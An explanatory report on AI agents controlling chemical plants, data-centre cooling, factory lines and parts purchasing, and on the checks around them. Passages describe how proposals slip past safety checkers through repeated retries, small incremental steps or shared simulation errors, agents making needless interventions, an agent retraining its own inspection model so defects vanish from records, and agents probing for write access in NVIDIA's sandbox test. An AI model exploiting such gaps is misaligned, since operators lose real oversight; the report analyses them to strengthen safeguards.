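In one scenario, much like the tank example in reverse, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column started leaking. With only a range check, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setpoint to another permitted value, and the controller then drained the drum faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. With the digital twin, the agent instead cut production and raised a temperature setpoint, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

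More information did not reliably prevent such mistakes. In a follow-up test on six scenarios that had gone badly, the models received extra details about the plant's controls and behaviour. In several runs they still proposed sending more liquid from the draining drum back to the column.

The comparison does not include the effect of delay, because the researchers paused the plant during each decision. GPT-5 nano took about two minutes per decision with the digital twin and 28 seconds with fixed rules alone. Mistral 7B, running on the researchers' hardware, took nearly seven minutes with the digital twin. In the fastest scenario, the plant stops 6.9 minutes after a pump fails. The monitoring software took up to two minutes to confirm that fault in a separate test, so Mistral 7B's answer would typically have come too late.

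### When the simulation is wrong

The digital twin in *OperAItor* copied the simulated plant exactly, including any fault already under way. Gill and colleagues' twin probably included the clog too, since the fault settings were in a configuration file that all parts of the program shared. A twin of a real plant would not have this advantage.

A simulation is most likely to be wrong in abnormal conditions, when the plant most needs it. In the tank example, suppose a blockage has cut the outflow from 12 to 6 cubic metres an hour, but the simulation still uses 12. It would predict a steady level with the pump at 50 percent, although the tank would overflow in 40 minutes. An agent's proposal to leave the pump alone would therefore pass the check.

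Alhazmi made a more realistic test by running the simulation without information about which disturbance had hit the Tennessee Eastman plant. Each proposal had to stay within fixed limits and, for most changes, pass a six-hour simulation. Some actions proposed by GLM-5.2 passed the simulation but later contributed to plant shutdowns. Alhazmi expects this weakness to persist in a real plant.

Alhazmi also measured what the checks contributed by removing them. Claude Sonnet 5, at high reasoning effort, kept the plant within its limits in all 39 episodes with every check in place, without the simulation check, and with no checks. The simulation check had rejected none of the model's proposals, and the fixed limits had rejected only three. Alhazmi concludes that the good decisions were the model's own and that the checks are a separate layer of protection.

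The first conclusion is well supported for this model and plant, though even without the checks, the agent could choose only from a short menu of actions, none of which moved a valve directly. The claim of separate protection is weaker because the agent could try an action in the same simulation before proposing it and discard anything the checker would have rejected. If the simulation wrongly shows that an action is safe, both the agent and the checker are relying on the same error.

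### Bad readings in both the agent and the checker

A correct simulation still gives a wrong answer if it starts from wrong data. Suppose the level sensor in a 3-metre tank reads 2 metres when the water is really 2.8 metres deep. An agent proposes raising the pump from 50 to 55 percent, which would raise the level by 0.3 metres an hour. The simulation starts at 2 metres and predicts 2.3 after an hour, so the change passes the test, but the real tank overflows after 40 minutes.

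The published tests barely address this problem. *OperAItor* includes a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low, but its digital twin and safety trips use the true pressure. The bad reading can therefore mislead the agent but does not affect the checks. Alhazmi's benchmark has no sensor faults.

Misra and colleagues check the evidence separately from the action. The agent must cite evidence from a trusted source, and "verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid proposals when the evidence is poor. In *OperAItor*, which uses these rules, a language model's own diagnosis can't serve as the required evidence. This should stop an agent from acting on a reading it has invented. It protects less against sensor drift, because a drifting sensor is still treated as a trusted source until somebody notices the problem.

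Comparing instruments can reveal the drift. If the flow meters show more water entering the tank than leaving it while the level reading stays the same, at least one of the three instruments is wrong. Alhazmi's software makes these comparisons and reports large mismatches to the model. A separate level switch that stops the pump when the tank is nearly full would also help, because it does not depend on the faulty sensor.

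### Hazards that no rule covers

Misra and colleagues acknowledge that missing procedures or wrong limits in a plant's rule set can produce misleading verdicts, and that passing does not certify safety. They propose that engineers review the rules and record the reason for each one. This should improve the rules, but a review can still miss a hazard.

In a separate test of the rules on the acetone plant, Vyas and Mercangöz submitted proposals designed to be unacceptable, and the rules blocked them in only 12 of 20 cases. Reasons for blocking included trying to bypass a safety function and opening a relief path without the required evidence. The researchers do not explain what happened in the other eight cases.

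An action can also be unnecessary even if it satisfies every rule. Alhazmi included scenarios in which the ordinary controls could cope, so the agent should have done nothing. Across the four model set-ups, the agents intervened in 42 of 60 such episodes, and the checks accepted those actions. Only one of the episodes ended in a shutdown, but in a working plant, repeated needless changes would be a nuisance and could hide the effects of a real fault.

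Sometimes no good action exists. When the acetone plant's condenser lost most of its cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated kept the plant within its safety limits. The right response was to escalate, which an agent loop cannot do if it must always produce a change.

### Retrying until something passes

Retries let a model correct mistakes, but they also make it more likely that an unsafe proposal will pass through a gap in the check. Suppose the tank simulation covers one hour. It rejects a pump speed of 75 percent, then 70 percent, which would cause an overflow after 50 minutes. It accepts 65 percent because the water is only 2.9 metres deep at the end of the hour, but the tank would overflow about seven minutes later.

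The simulation check in *OperAItor* would catch this because it also measures how much an action reduces the safety margin. The margin is 1 at the normal level and 0 at the limit, and the check rejects any action that lowers it by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. At 65 percent speed, the water would be 2.45 metres deep after half an hour. The margin would be 0.55 instead of 1, so the check would reject the proposal even though its simulation covers only 30 minutes.

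Several small steps can still get past it. Raising the pump speed to 56 percent lowers the margin by 0.18, which passes. Raising it to 62 percent half an hour later lowers the margin by another 0.18 compared with staying at 56 percent, which also passes. If nobody intervenes, the tank overflows about 98 minutes after the first change.

A proposal can also pass on a retry because its record has improved, even if the action is no better. Many of the rejections under the fixed rules in *OperAItor* were for missing procedure steps or evidence that was not in the plant's log. In the later version of the system, an agent could correct the record and resubmit the same action, which is reasonable if the action was sound and the record was incomplete.

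*OperAItor* handles running out of retries better than the two 2025 frameworks. After four failed proposals, the set-ups with fixed rules or a second language-model call send nothing new to the plant. The digital-twin set-up sends the best proposal only if the simulation predicts a better result than doing nothing. This fallback mattered because, when GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, only 3 percent of its first proposals passed the digital-twin check.

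Small steps were also a problem in Alhazmi's tests, where in both of GLM-5.2's shutdowns the model made a series of changes that were each acceptable on their own. Alhazmi suggests checking how the whole episode is developing, which would require the checker to track earlier actions and compare the plant's actual behaviour with the simulation's predictions.

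## From advice to direct action: data-centre cooling and a circuit-board line

Intel plans to run facilities with almost no staff, which would mean letting software take many actions that now need an engineer's approval. Google already lets software do a narrower job, cooling its data centres. In 2016 the software recommended settings that operators applied by hand, and by 2018 it was applying them itself.

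Google's software chooses values for a fixed set of controls. A factory design from the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) gives a language-model agent a much wider range of tools, including one that sends robots to move circuit boards.

### Recommendations for operators

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended change would keep the site within its operating limits.

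In a live test, the team turned the recommendations on and off. With them on, cooling energy fell by 40 percent and PUE overhead, the energy spent on everything except computing, fell by 15 percent. If a site draws 11.2 megawatts and its computers use 10 of them, the overhead is 1.2 megawatts, so a 15 percent cut saves 0.18 megawatts, or 1.6 percent of the site's electricity. That is much less than 40 percent, but still a lot of money for a large company. Evans and Gao show a typical day of testing but do not say how long the test lasted.

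### Direct control

The operators asked for the system to act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the recommendations had taught them useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but took too much effort to carry out. The technology site 9to5Google adds that they wanted finer and more frequent changes with fewer mistakes. The new system recalculates every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is too often for anyone to sensibly enter the values by hand. Saving effort is a good reason to automate, but it does not show that the settings are safe without review.

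In each cycle, the networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software discards any combination whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies its safety limits. The operators wrote these limits, and the software applies them in the cloud. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen settings against a second list of limits before applying them.

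If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches control to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid jolting the equipment. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and the conventional rules that used to run the cooling then take over. This fallback works because those rules are complete and do not depend on the AI.

Google also restricted the software to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allows. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gives up some energy savings for safety, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

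The improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. Both figures are relative to the sites' historical performance, so they do not show that direct control saved less than the 40 percent from the on/off test. Gamble and Gao credit the growth to more training data, but they do not say whether they adjusted for the season, and weather may have contributed. The record starts in September, and one operator praised the system for using winter conditions to make colder water.

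They also do not report how often the local system rejected a setting, control fell back to the old rules, or operators stepped in. Those counts would be better evidence about safety than the energy savings are.

### Trials in commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment in far more detail. Reinforcement learning means learning which actions work well from the results of earlier ones. The team worked with Trane, which supplies building control systems, to adapt the data-centre method to a university campus and to a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

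The system controlled 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 limits on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and 24 measurements that had to stay within bounds. Where the ten disagreed, the system assumed a worse outcome. It accepted a combination only if

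*μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*

where *μ* is the average prediction for a measurement, *σ* is the spread among the networks, and *u* is the upper limit. It then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use plus spread.

For example, suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F.

| Combination | Predicted power and spread | Predicted peak temperature and spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 kW | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | Chosen, at a cautious 510 kW |
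| B | 480 ± 50 kW | 44.0 ± 0.4°F | Allowed, but a cautious 530 kW |
| C | 450 ± 5 kW | 44.8 ± 0.5°F | Rejected, since it could reach 45.3°F |

The system experimented in 5 percent of its decisions, about 14 a day. In those decisions it counted uncertainty in a combination's favour, so it would have been more likely to choose B than A, though the limits still applied. Such experiments are tolerable when each one is a small change to a chiller and the system can reverse that change five minutes later.

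To measure savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI and Trane's conventional controller for three months at each site. They excluded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The AI used 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the mixed-use building, and it kept measurements within bounds about as often as the conventional controller did.

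This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with past performance, and the savings are a good deal smaller. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so savings at an average building could be larger. But the AI did better in cool weather and at low load, and the trials ran between seasons, so a hot summer could reduce the savings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trials as two field experiments, not as proof of a broad, lasting rollout.

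### Good predictions from a model that ignored its own actions

Early in the project, the networks predicted the plant's behaviour well, but their predictions barely depended on the settings they were supposed to choose. The conventional controller had nearly always responded to the same conditions in the same way, so a network could predict energy use from the weather and the load alone. Such a model can pass every test of forecasting accuracy and still be useless for control, because it cannot predict what happens if somebody turns off a chiller.

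Luo and colleagues found the problem by testing the model on single changes. They took a recorded moment when two chillers were running, changed the number to one, and checked whether the predicted energy use moved as engineers and past data suggested it should. They built tests for a few dozen such relationships, and the combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They also ended up training on data from when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional controller.

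Writing the limits was difficult too. The building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some rules conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that the conventional controller took routinely, so the team relaxed them.

Hand-written rules, rather than the AI, determined how many chillers to run, because switching a chiller on or off has effects that last for hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

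By default, the conventional controller ran each plant, and a building operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the AI's settings. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the AI exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action. The researchers and Trane could also turn the AI off if they disliked its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to turn it back on.

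These protections would miss an error in the main temperature sensor on the supply pipe, as one of the AI's successes shows. A sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly the 45°F limit. That was correct if the chiller's sensor was wrong. If the main sensor had been reading 2°F low instead, the AI would have received the same readings and sent out water at 47°F without tripping any limit based on the main sensor.

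### A suspect circuit board

NVIDIA calls its design the Factory Operations Blueprint, or FOX. Developers connect it to a plant's existing data and machines. A factory manager agent, built on a language model, interprets tasks, coordinates specialist agents and keeps a memory that carries information from one task to the next.

The published example is a line where machines place small components on circuit boards and solder them. A camera system inspects the boards and raises an alert when one looks defective.

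| Step | What the software does | Advice or action |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The camera system flags a board | Starts the agents' work |
| Second inspection | A vision model examines the board again | Advice, but the result can decide whether the board moves |
| Transport | A fleet agent sends a robot to take the board to rework | Action that moves goods, so the record of the board's location has to change too |
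| Investigation | Another agent looks for abnormal patterns in process data | Advice |
| Report | The system writes a PDF with evidence and a proposed correction | Advice until somebody applies the correction |

The second inspection only reads images, but if no person checks its result before the robot acts, that result is in effect a command. Wrongly clearing a defective board is worse than sending a good one to rework, because the defective board may go into a product, while the unnecessary rework only takes up some of a technician's time.

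Identity errors could be worse than either. If the agent confuses the serial numbers of two boards, the robot takes the good one to rework, the defective one continues down the line, and the plant's records show the problem as fixed. A barcode scan at pickup would catch this without any AI.

NVIDIA demonstrated the fleet agent with its Isaac Sim robot simulator and ROS 2, a common software framework for robots. A simulator is a sensible place to start, but a working factory also has blocked aisles, mislabelled trays and people walking around.

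The step after the report matters most. Suppose the agent concludes that the soldering oven is too cool and proposes raising its temperature by 5 degrees. If the proposal is only advice, an engineer spends a few minutes reviewing it. If the plant later lets the agent change the oven temperature itself, a wrong diagnosis affects every board that follows, whereas a wrong robot trip affects only one.

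An agent can also have authority over the inspection itself. When NVIDIA announced FOX in June 2026, it said that factory manager agents could find gaps in a model's accuracy, gather or generate training data, retrain the model and put it back into production. If a retrained inspection model overlooked a type of defect, it would stop raising the alerts that start the process for that defect. No error would appear, and the recorded number of defects would fall, which could look like an improvement.

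NVIDIA has also published an agent for industrial alarms that only gives advice. It takes one alarm, gathers past cases and procedures, and returns its observation, a suspected cause and a recommended action for a technician.

### Permissions and operator review

FOX leaves developers to define which decisions need an operator's review, so two factories could install the same design but give their agents very different authority.

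A program called OpenShell runs each agent in an isolated environment and enforces policies on which files, networks, tools and passwords the agent can use. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, a policy can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. On the circuit-board line, a plant could let the agent read oven temperatures but not change them, and let it send robots only between the line and the rework station. The plant could also require a quality engineer to approve a retrained model before it goes live.

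NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories*, a general design for company agents, is stricter. It blocks network connections unless a policy allows them and requires human approval for every action that changes something. On the circuit-board line, a person would have to approve each robot trip. Many plants would relax this rule because it is tedious, which is reasonable for actions on single boards if they still require approval for changes to ovens and inspection models.

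NVIDIA tested OpenShell by having agents try to gain write access to a protected code repository, in sessions totalling nine hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one request that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and the agents never wrote to the repository. The result supports having a fixed check behind an AI reviewer. However, the approved request was malformed, so it is less clear what would have happened with a better-formed one.

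Agents may also go outside their tasks without being attacked. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports NVIDIA's view that this can happen when an agent encounters a blocked action, a bug, a missing tool or undefined instructions, and that long tasks increase the risk. NVIDIA therefore offers an optional monitor, Sentry, that runs on separate hardware and can stop an agent that tries to cross its boundary.

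These controls can establish that the agent may send a robot to the rework station, but not that this board needs rework.

### The suppliers' figures

All the published benefits of FOX come from NVIDIA and its partners, and most are forecasts. Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer, projects an 80 percent improvement in the time needed to find root causes and a 10 percent drop in machine failures. Its agents give managers answers and action plans alongside live production. Advantech, another manufacturer, lets a factory manager agent directly control heating, cooling and lighting in its own factories. Advantech projects energy savings of 10 percent, close to what Luo and colleagues measured on the campus, but NVIDIA describes no trial comparable to theirs.

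The electronics manufacturer Pegatron estimates that better use of robots will cut the cost of redundant equipment by 15 percent, because it will no longer need expensive standby machines. A factory also uses these machines when something breaks or the agent is switched off, so before selling them, the plant should check that it can still run without the agent.

At the Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, which makes more than a thousand products a year, agents built with FOX help plan rush orders by running simulations that weigh costs, existing orders, supplies and the set-up of each line. NVIDIA says the system can cut costs by up to 20 percent. It also says that using simulated prototypes and training images for inspection cameras can cut time to market by up to 40 percent, but that figure does not cover the planning agents. Both figures are best cases, and the averages could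 be much lower.

A simulated production plan is advice until somebody releases it to the line. Siemens and NVIDIA want to go beyond such advice, and in a joint press release they name Erlangen as the first blueprint for fully AI-driven factories, which would test improvements on a digital twin and then turn them into changes on the shop floor.

### Which of Google's safeguards carry over

Google's system could choose from billions of possible actions, according to Gamble and Gao. Each was a combination of the same controls, so software could score them all on the same scale. A general agent instead strings together tool calls. With 20 tools and ten calls, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences, even before the agent specifies which board, which robot or what to write, and each result may change what the next call means.

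| Google's safeguard | With a general factory agent |
|---|---|
| Human override | Carries over, but stopping the agent does not undo finished moves or changed records |
| Fallback to ordinary control | Carries over if the old procedure still works, such as a technician collecting flagged boards |
| Gradual handover | Needs redesign, since a robot may be halfway to the rework station |
| Constant communication | Carries over, and a lost connection should block new actions |
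| Monitoring of limits | Carries over for speeds and temperatures, but not for the quality of a diagnosis |
| Second check on site | Carries over one tool at a time, with separate rules for each |
| Discarding uncertain actions | Depends on a fixed set of actions that software can score |

The last safeguard is the hardest to replace when the agent is a language model. Ten networks' predictions of a temperature can differ by a measurable amount. A plant could run the agent ten times and compare its proposals, but all ten runs may share the same mistaken diagnosis.

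Persistent memory adds another difficulty. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day but could run the same tests on each new version, whereas an agent's memory can change after any task. If the agent stores a note that alerts from one camera are usually false, it may treat the next real defect differently, even though the model, tools and permissions have not changed since engineers tested them. The plant can require approval for such notes, or test the agent with its current memory as well as an empty one.

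A plant can recover much of what made Google's system manageable by limiting the actions an agent can take, while still letting it read widely. On the circuit-board line, the agent could search any record but could only hold a board, send it to rework, or call a technician. Engineers can write and test a check for each of those actions. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) shows that researchers still see value in this narrow approach, as it aims for small, auditable changes to the cooling of the Frontier supercomputer.

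### Evidence before each increase in authority

Before an agent that only reads data starts to propose actions, engineers should test it by replaying past events and counting the faults it misses, its false alarms and the causes it misidentifies. The events should include some where the right answer is to do nothing. For the circuit-board line, engineers could use boards whose defects technicians have already confirmed.

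Before an approved proposal takes effect automatically, engineers need to know whether the agent's model correctly represents the effects of its actions. The cooling trials show that good predictions do not establish this. Engineers can test it by changing one thing at a time, as Luo and colleagues did, or by running the agent alongside normal work and comparing its proposals with what people did and what happened next. A simulation can help if it represents the fault correctly. Engineers should also test the systems that carry out and record the agent's actions, for instance by cutting the connection after the robot has picked up a board but before the record changes.

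An agent needs the most evidence before it acts without approval, since nobody will be there to catch a mistake. Suppose an agent has made 300 approved robot trips without moving a wrong board. If the trips are independent, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A line with 200 trips a day could then see two wrong moves a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000, at the same confidence, takes about 3,000 trips without an error. A plant can collect that many single-board trips in a few weeks. Oven changes might happen only once a day, so collecting 3,000 would take about eight years. The plant should therefore keep requiring approval for oven changes unless an independent check can catch a bad setting.

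The plant should also compare the agent with the existing method on alternate days or shifts, and switch the agent off to see whether people and conventional controls can take over. A fallback that nobody has used for a year may no longer work, especially if the staff who knew the old procedure have left.

The plant can then extend the agent's authority one action at a time, starting with a narrow range of settings, as Google did. Changing the language model or adding a tool invalidates some of the earlier evidence. If the agent made its 3,000 correct trips with one model and the plant installs another, the plant should go back to approving trips at least until the new model has passed the same tests.

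## Judging whether spare parts will arrive in time

A pump can break down even if an agent correctly diagnoses a worn bearing and an engineer approves the order for a new one the same day, because the new bearing may arrive too late. In the cooling-water pump example, the old bearing has four to eight weeks left and a new one takes five weeks to arrive. If failure is equally likely at any time in that range, the pump has a one in four chance of failing before the new bearing arrives, even if the supplier delivers on time.

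### What can go wrong with a part

| Problem | Example | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | A bearing arrives two weeks after the promised date | The supplier's past promised and actual dates |
| Single supplier | The only factory that makes a seal closes for a month | The list of approved manufacturers |
| Discontinued part | The maker of a motor drive has stopped producing it | The manufacturer's product notices |
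| Wrong substitute | A gasket fits the pipe but dissolves in the chemical inside | The material specification for that pipe |
| Counterfeit | A dealer sells a used bearing as new under a copied label | The manufacturer's serial numbers |
| Supplier failure | A dealer takes a deposit and goes bankrupt | Financial filings and court records |

When the only manufacturer discontinues a part, buyers often turn to dealers with leftover stock and to substitutes, which makes counterfeits and wrong parts more likely. Single suppliers are common for some specialized materials. Over 90 percent of the strategic materials that the US Defense Department found to be in short supply in fiscal year 2023 had one domestic supplier or none (Roberts, 2025, *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Illuminate Supply Chain Risk*).

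### From a failure forecast to a delivery date

An agent has to combine records from several systems to judge whether a part will arrive in time. It takes the predicted failure date from the monitoring software and looks up the part number for that machine. It then checks the stock in the storeroom and subtracts anything that other work orders have reserved. If nothing is left, it looks for an order already on its way before estimating how long a new order would take.

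If the manufacturer has given the bearing a new part number, a search for the old number may show no stock even though three bearings are on the shelf.

The delivery time in a supplier's catalogue can also be misleading. Suppose a supplier promises 14 days, but its last six deliveries took 13, 14, 14, 16, 19 and 38 days, an average of 19. An agent should use the actual delivery times, including the 38-day one.

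According to Bradley and colleagues, the decision at Intel also depends on the maintenance crew's availability and the production schedule. Each automatic work order lists the required parts, the predicted failure date and a confidence level. The models' confidence appears to be a number between 0 and 1, but a planner would learn more from a range of dates, which would show whether the failure could come two days before the predicted date or ten.

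### Intel's resin example

In an example from Bradley and colleagues, if new resin takes 14 days to arrive, the alert comes 21 days before the predicted failure, which leaves a margin of 7 days. They do not give the error in either figure, so the errors below are illustrative.

Suppose the failure date has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 days, the delivery time has one of 4 days, and the two errors are independent. The variances add, so the gap between delivery and failure has a standard deviation of √(5² + 4²) = 6.4 days. The resin is late if the errors use up the whole margin:

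P(late) = 1 − Φ(7 / 6.4) = 1 − Φ(1.09) ≈ 14%

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the delivery error is 12 days, the standard deviation of the gap rises to 13 days, and the chance that the resin arrives late rises to about 30 percent. The average delivery still takes 14 days, so an agent that only compares 14 with 21 would report in both cases that the resin will arrive in time.

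| Situation | Margin | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the resin is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure error 5 days, delivery error 4 | 7 days | 6.4 days | 14% |
| Same, but the order waits 3 days for approval | 4 days | 6.4 days | 27% |
| Perfect failure forecast, delivery error 4 | 7 days | 4 days | 4% |
| Failure error 5 days, delivery error 12 | 7 days | 13 days | 30% |
| Perfect failure forecast, delivery error 12 | 7 days | 12 days | 28% |

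A better failure forecast helps a lot when the supplier is reliable. A plant with an erratic supplier would gain hardly anything from one, and would benefit more from a second supplier or a spare in stock. Waiting three days for approval also nearly doubles the risk that the part will arrive too late.

The real risk could be higher than these figures. A normal distribution does not represent delivery times well, because deliveries are rarely ten days early but are sometimes a month late. The errors also may not be independent, because when chip production rises across the industry, resin fills up sooner and more factories order it at the same time. If early failures and late deliveries tend to coincide, with a correlation of 0.5, the 14 percent risk rises to about 19 percent.

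### The cost of ordering too early

An earlier alert lowers the risk of a late part, but it ties up money and storage space, and some parts deteriorate on the shelf. If technicians fit the resin as soon as it arrives, they throw away the remaining capacity of the old bed. An early order is also based on a less certain diagnosis, so the plant may buy resin and then discover that the analyser was faulty.

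If each day early costs *h* and each day late costs *b*, the total expected cost is lowest when

P(late) = *h* / (*h* + *b*)

For example, if storage costs $100 a day and a shortage costs $10,000 a day, the expected cost is lowest when the part has about a 1 percent chance of arriving late. The alert should then come 29 days before the predicted failure with the smaller delivery error, and 44 days before with the larger one. In practice it might have to come even earlier, because forecasts are usually less accurate further ahead.

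A 14 percent chance of being late is right only if being a day late costs about six times as much as being a day early. A delay that stopped production at a chip factory would cost far more than that. With errors like these, Intel would need an earlier alert, a spare supply of resin, or another bed that could take over.

Some parts take far longer to arrive than any of these forecasts cover. The chief information officer of the US Defense Logistics Agency said in October 2026 that some weapon-system parts take two to five years to buy, produce and deliver, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). A 90-day forecast like Intel's for resin would be too short for such parts, so buyers have to order them based on estimates of future demand, long before any particular machine shows signs of wear.

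### An agent that prepares parts orders

In April 2026 the consulting firms Accenture and Avanade announced a factory system they are developing with Microsoft. When a machine slows down or stops, the system's agents suggest likely causes and guide the operator through checks. If the checks are not enough, according to Accenture (2026), the system "helps prepare maintenance tickets or spare parts orders", and staff keep control of final decisions.

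The trade outlet Verdict wrote that the system can "initiate orders", which could suggest that it can place them, but Accenture's own wording supports only the claim that it prepares drafts. A buyer should confirm this by checking whether the agent's login can submit a purchase.

The announcement lists the data the agents use, including sensor readings, production records, equipment manuals, maintenance records and documents on how parts fail. It does not mention stock levels, suppliers' delivery records or purchase orders, though the system may get these through a separate connection. With only the listed data, an agent could work out which part a machine needs but not whether the part would arrive in time.

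The paper maker Kruger and the manufacturer Nissha Metallizing Solutions were testing the system, with a general release planned for later in 2026. Accenture reports no measured results. Kruger's chief operating officer says that cutting average repair time by 10 to 15 percent would save millions of dollars across its sites, but that doesn't show the system can achieve such a cut.

### Supplier scores at the US Defense Logistics Agency

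The US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys parts, fuel and food for the military, has used machine learning to assess suppliers since at least 2018. Its Business Decision Analytics tool does much of the supplier checking that an AI purchasing agent would need, though it is not itself a language-model agent.

The tool draws on commercial data about bankruptcies, late payments, lawsuits, ownership and time in business (Defense One, *DLA turns to analytics to fight fraudulent contractors*, 2017). It also analyses suppliers' behaviour, past performance and patterns of fraud (Reece, *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support*, 2025). Before the agency awards a contract, the tool flags risks from the supplier, the item and the price, and recommends ways to reduce them. Federal News Network reported that in 2018 the tool scanned about a million bids a day and identified more than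 350 high-risk supplier codes in roughly five months.

One of its targets is a fraud that the agency calls CAGE jacking, after the CAGE code that identifies each government supplier. A fraudster registers a new code in a real company's name but with different bank details, wins a contract, and delivers bad parts or none. In a related fraud, CAGE hopping, the fraudster collects payment and switches to a new code before being caught.

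The agency's purchasing rule, *Business Decision Analytics (BDA) dashboard*, leaves decisions to contracting officers. They may choose whether to use the dashboard, and they may not rely on it alone to reject a supplier or judge a price. If the dashboard's data conflict with the original source, the original source takes precedence. The rule suggests using the dashboard for first-time purchases, new suppliers, critical items and sudden price rises.

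This rule is sensible, but a flag can have more force in practice. A senior official told Federal News Network in 2018 that the tool let the agency add controls to its systems to stop high-risk companies from getting business. The scale of buying also limits human review. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 DLA Annual Report* lists more than 11,000 awards a day, with 94 percent of orders automated. Most of these are deliveries under long-term contracts with suppliers the agency has already chosen, but a supplier can get into trouble after the contract begins.

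The published results are limited. Roberts writes that by May 2025 the models had analysed 43,000 vendors and marked more than 19,000 as potentially high risk. Information from the tool also prompted an investigation in which a supplier pleaded guilty after passing off parts made in Turkey as American. This one conviction shows that the tool can find a real fraud, but it doesn't show how often the tool is right.

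A tool that flags 44 percent of vendors will catch many bad ones even if it is not very accurate. If 2 percent of vendors, or 860 companies, were fraudulent and the tool flagged all of them, only about one flag in 22 would point to a fraudulent one. The flags also cover ordinary problems such as high prices and poor quality, which are more common than fraud, so the share of correct flags may be much higher. DLA could check by scoring vendors on the data it had three years ago, then comparing later deliveries from flagged and unflagged vendors.

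Roberts, the agency's chief information officer, presents the tool as a template for the wider Defense Department. That seems premature without an error rate. The department's broader record on fraud is also poor. GAO's *DOD Fraud Risk Management* (2025) reports that the department had not implemented 13 of 17 recommendations from government auditors as of May 2025.

The agency is moving towards more automation. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that nearly 200 agentic bots were running autonomously there in September 2026. Some may be older software under a newer name, since the agency already had 182 active bots according to the 2025 annual report.

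### Old and missing supplier data

A supplier record can be accurate when entered but wrong by the time an agent reads it. The Pentagon's separate supplier score uses three years of performance data, according to the Supplier Performance Risk System's *Supplier Risk*. A company could therefore still score well a week after going bankrupt, or badly a year after fixing its late deliveries.

The agent should therefore show the date of every record it relies on, and get the supplier to confirm its stock and shipping date before anyone places an urgent order. It should also read the original record where it can. DLA is building a single authoritative source for its data, which should reduce conflicts between copies. But an error in that source would reach every user, so staff need a quick way to correct it.

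Missing data can make a supply look more reliable than it is. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that more than 200,000 suppliers help produce US defence goods, but that the government's main procurement database gives little information about where those goods are made. If two dealers get a valve from the same factory, an agent without that information may count them as two independent sources. For critical parts, the buyer should ask each dealer for the manufacturer and the production site.

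Roberts has argued against waiting for perfect data, since people already make decisions with imperfect data (speech reported in Defense Logistics Agency, 2026). This argument is reasonable for an agent that suggests which supplier to call first, but weaker for one that places orders, because an experienced buyer may know that a record is out of date when the agent doesn't.

### Rejecting a good supplier

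An honest company can get a bad score because it is new, has few past contracts, or shares a name with another business. CAGE jacking could also harm the company whose name the fraudster used, if complaints about the bad parts end up on its record. The buyer should check the supplier's code, address and bank details before accepting such a warning.

The Pentagon's system ranks suppliers against one another and assigns each one of five colours, so a supplier's colour can get worse because its competitors improved. A plant that needs to know whether a bearing will arrive on time would learn more from the supplier's delivery record.

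A language model can also misread a bid. Trax International, a defence contractor, is suing over a US Army contract worth about $450 million. *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports the company's claim that the Army used AI that hallucinated several times and made its bid look weaker than the winner's. The claim is unproven and concerns a services contract. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Defense Department increasingly uses AI in important bid evaluations. An industry lawyer expects more such complaints, but says misuse could be hard to prove if agencies do not report their use of AI.

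Before a plant rejects a supplier on an agent's advice, a person should compare each stated reason with the original document. The supplier should be able to see the reasons and correct any errors. The plant should also check whether the agent recommends rejecting small or new suppliers more often than their delivery records justify.

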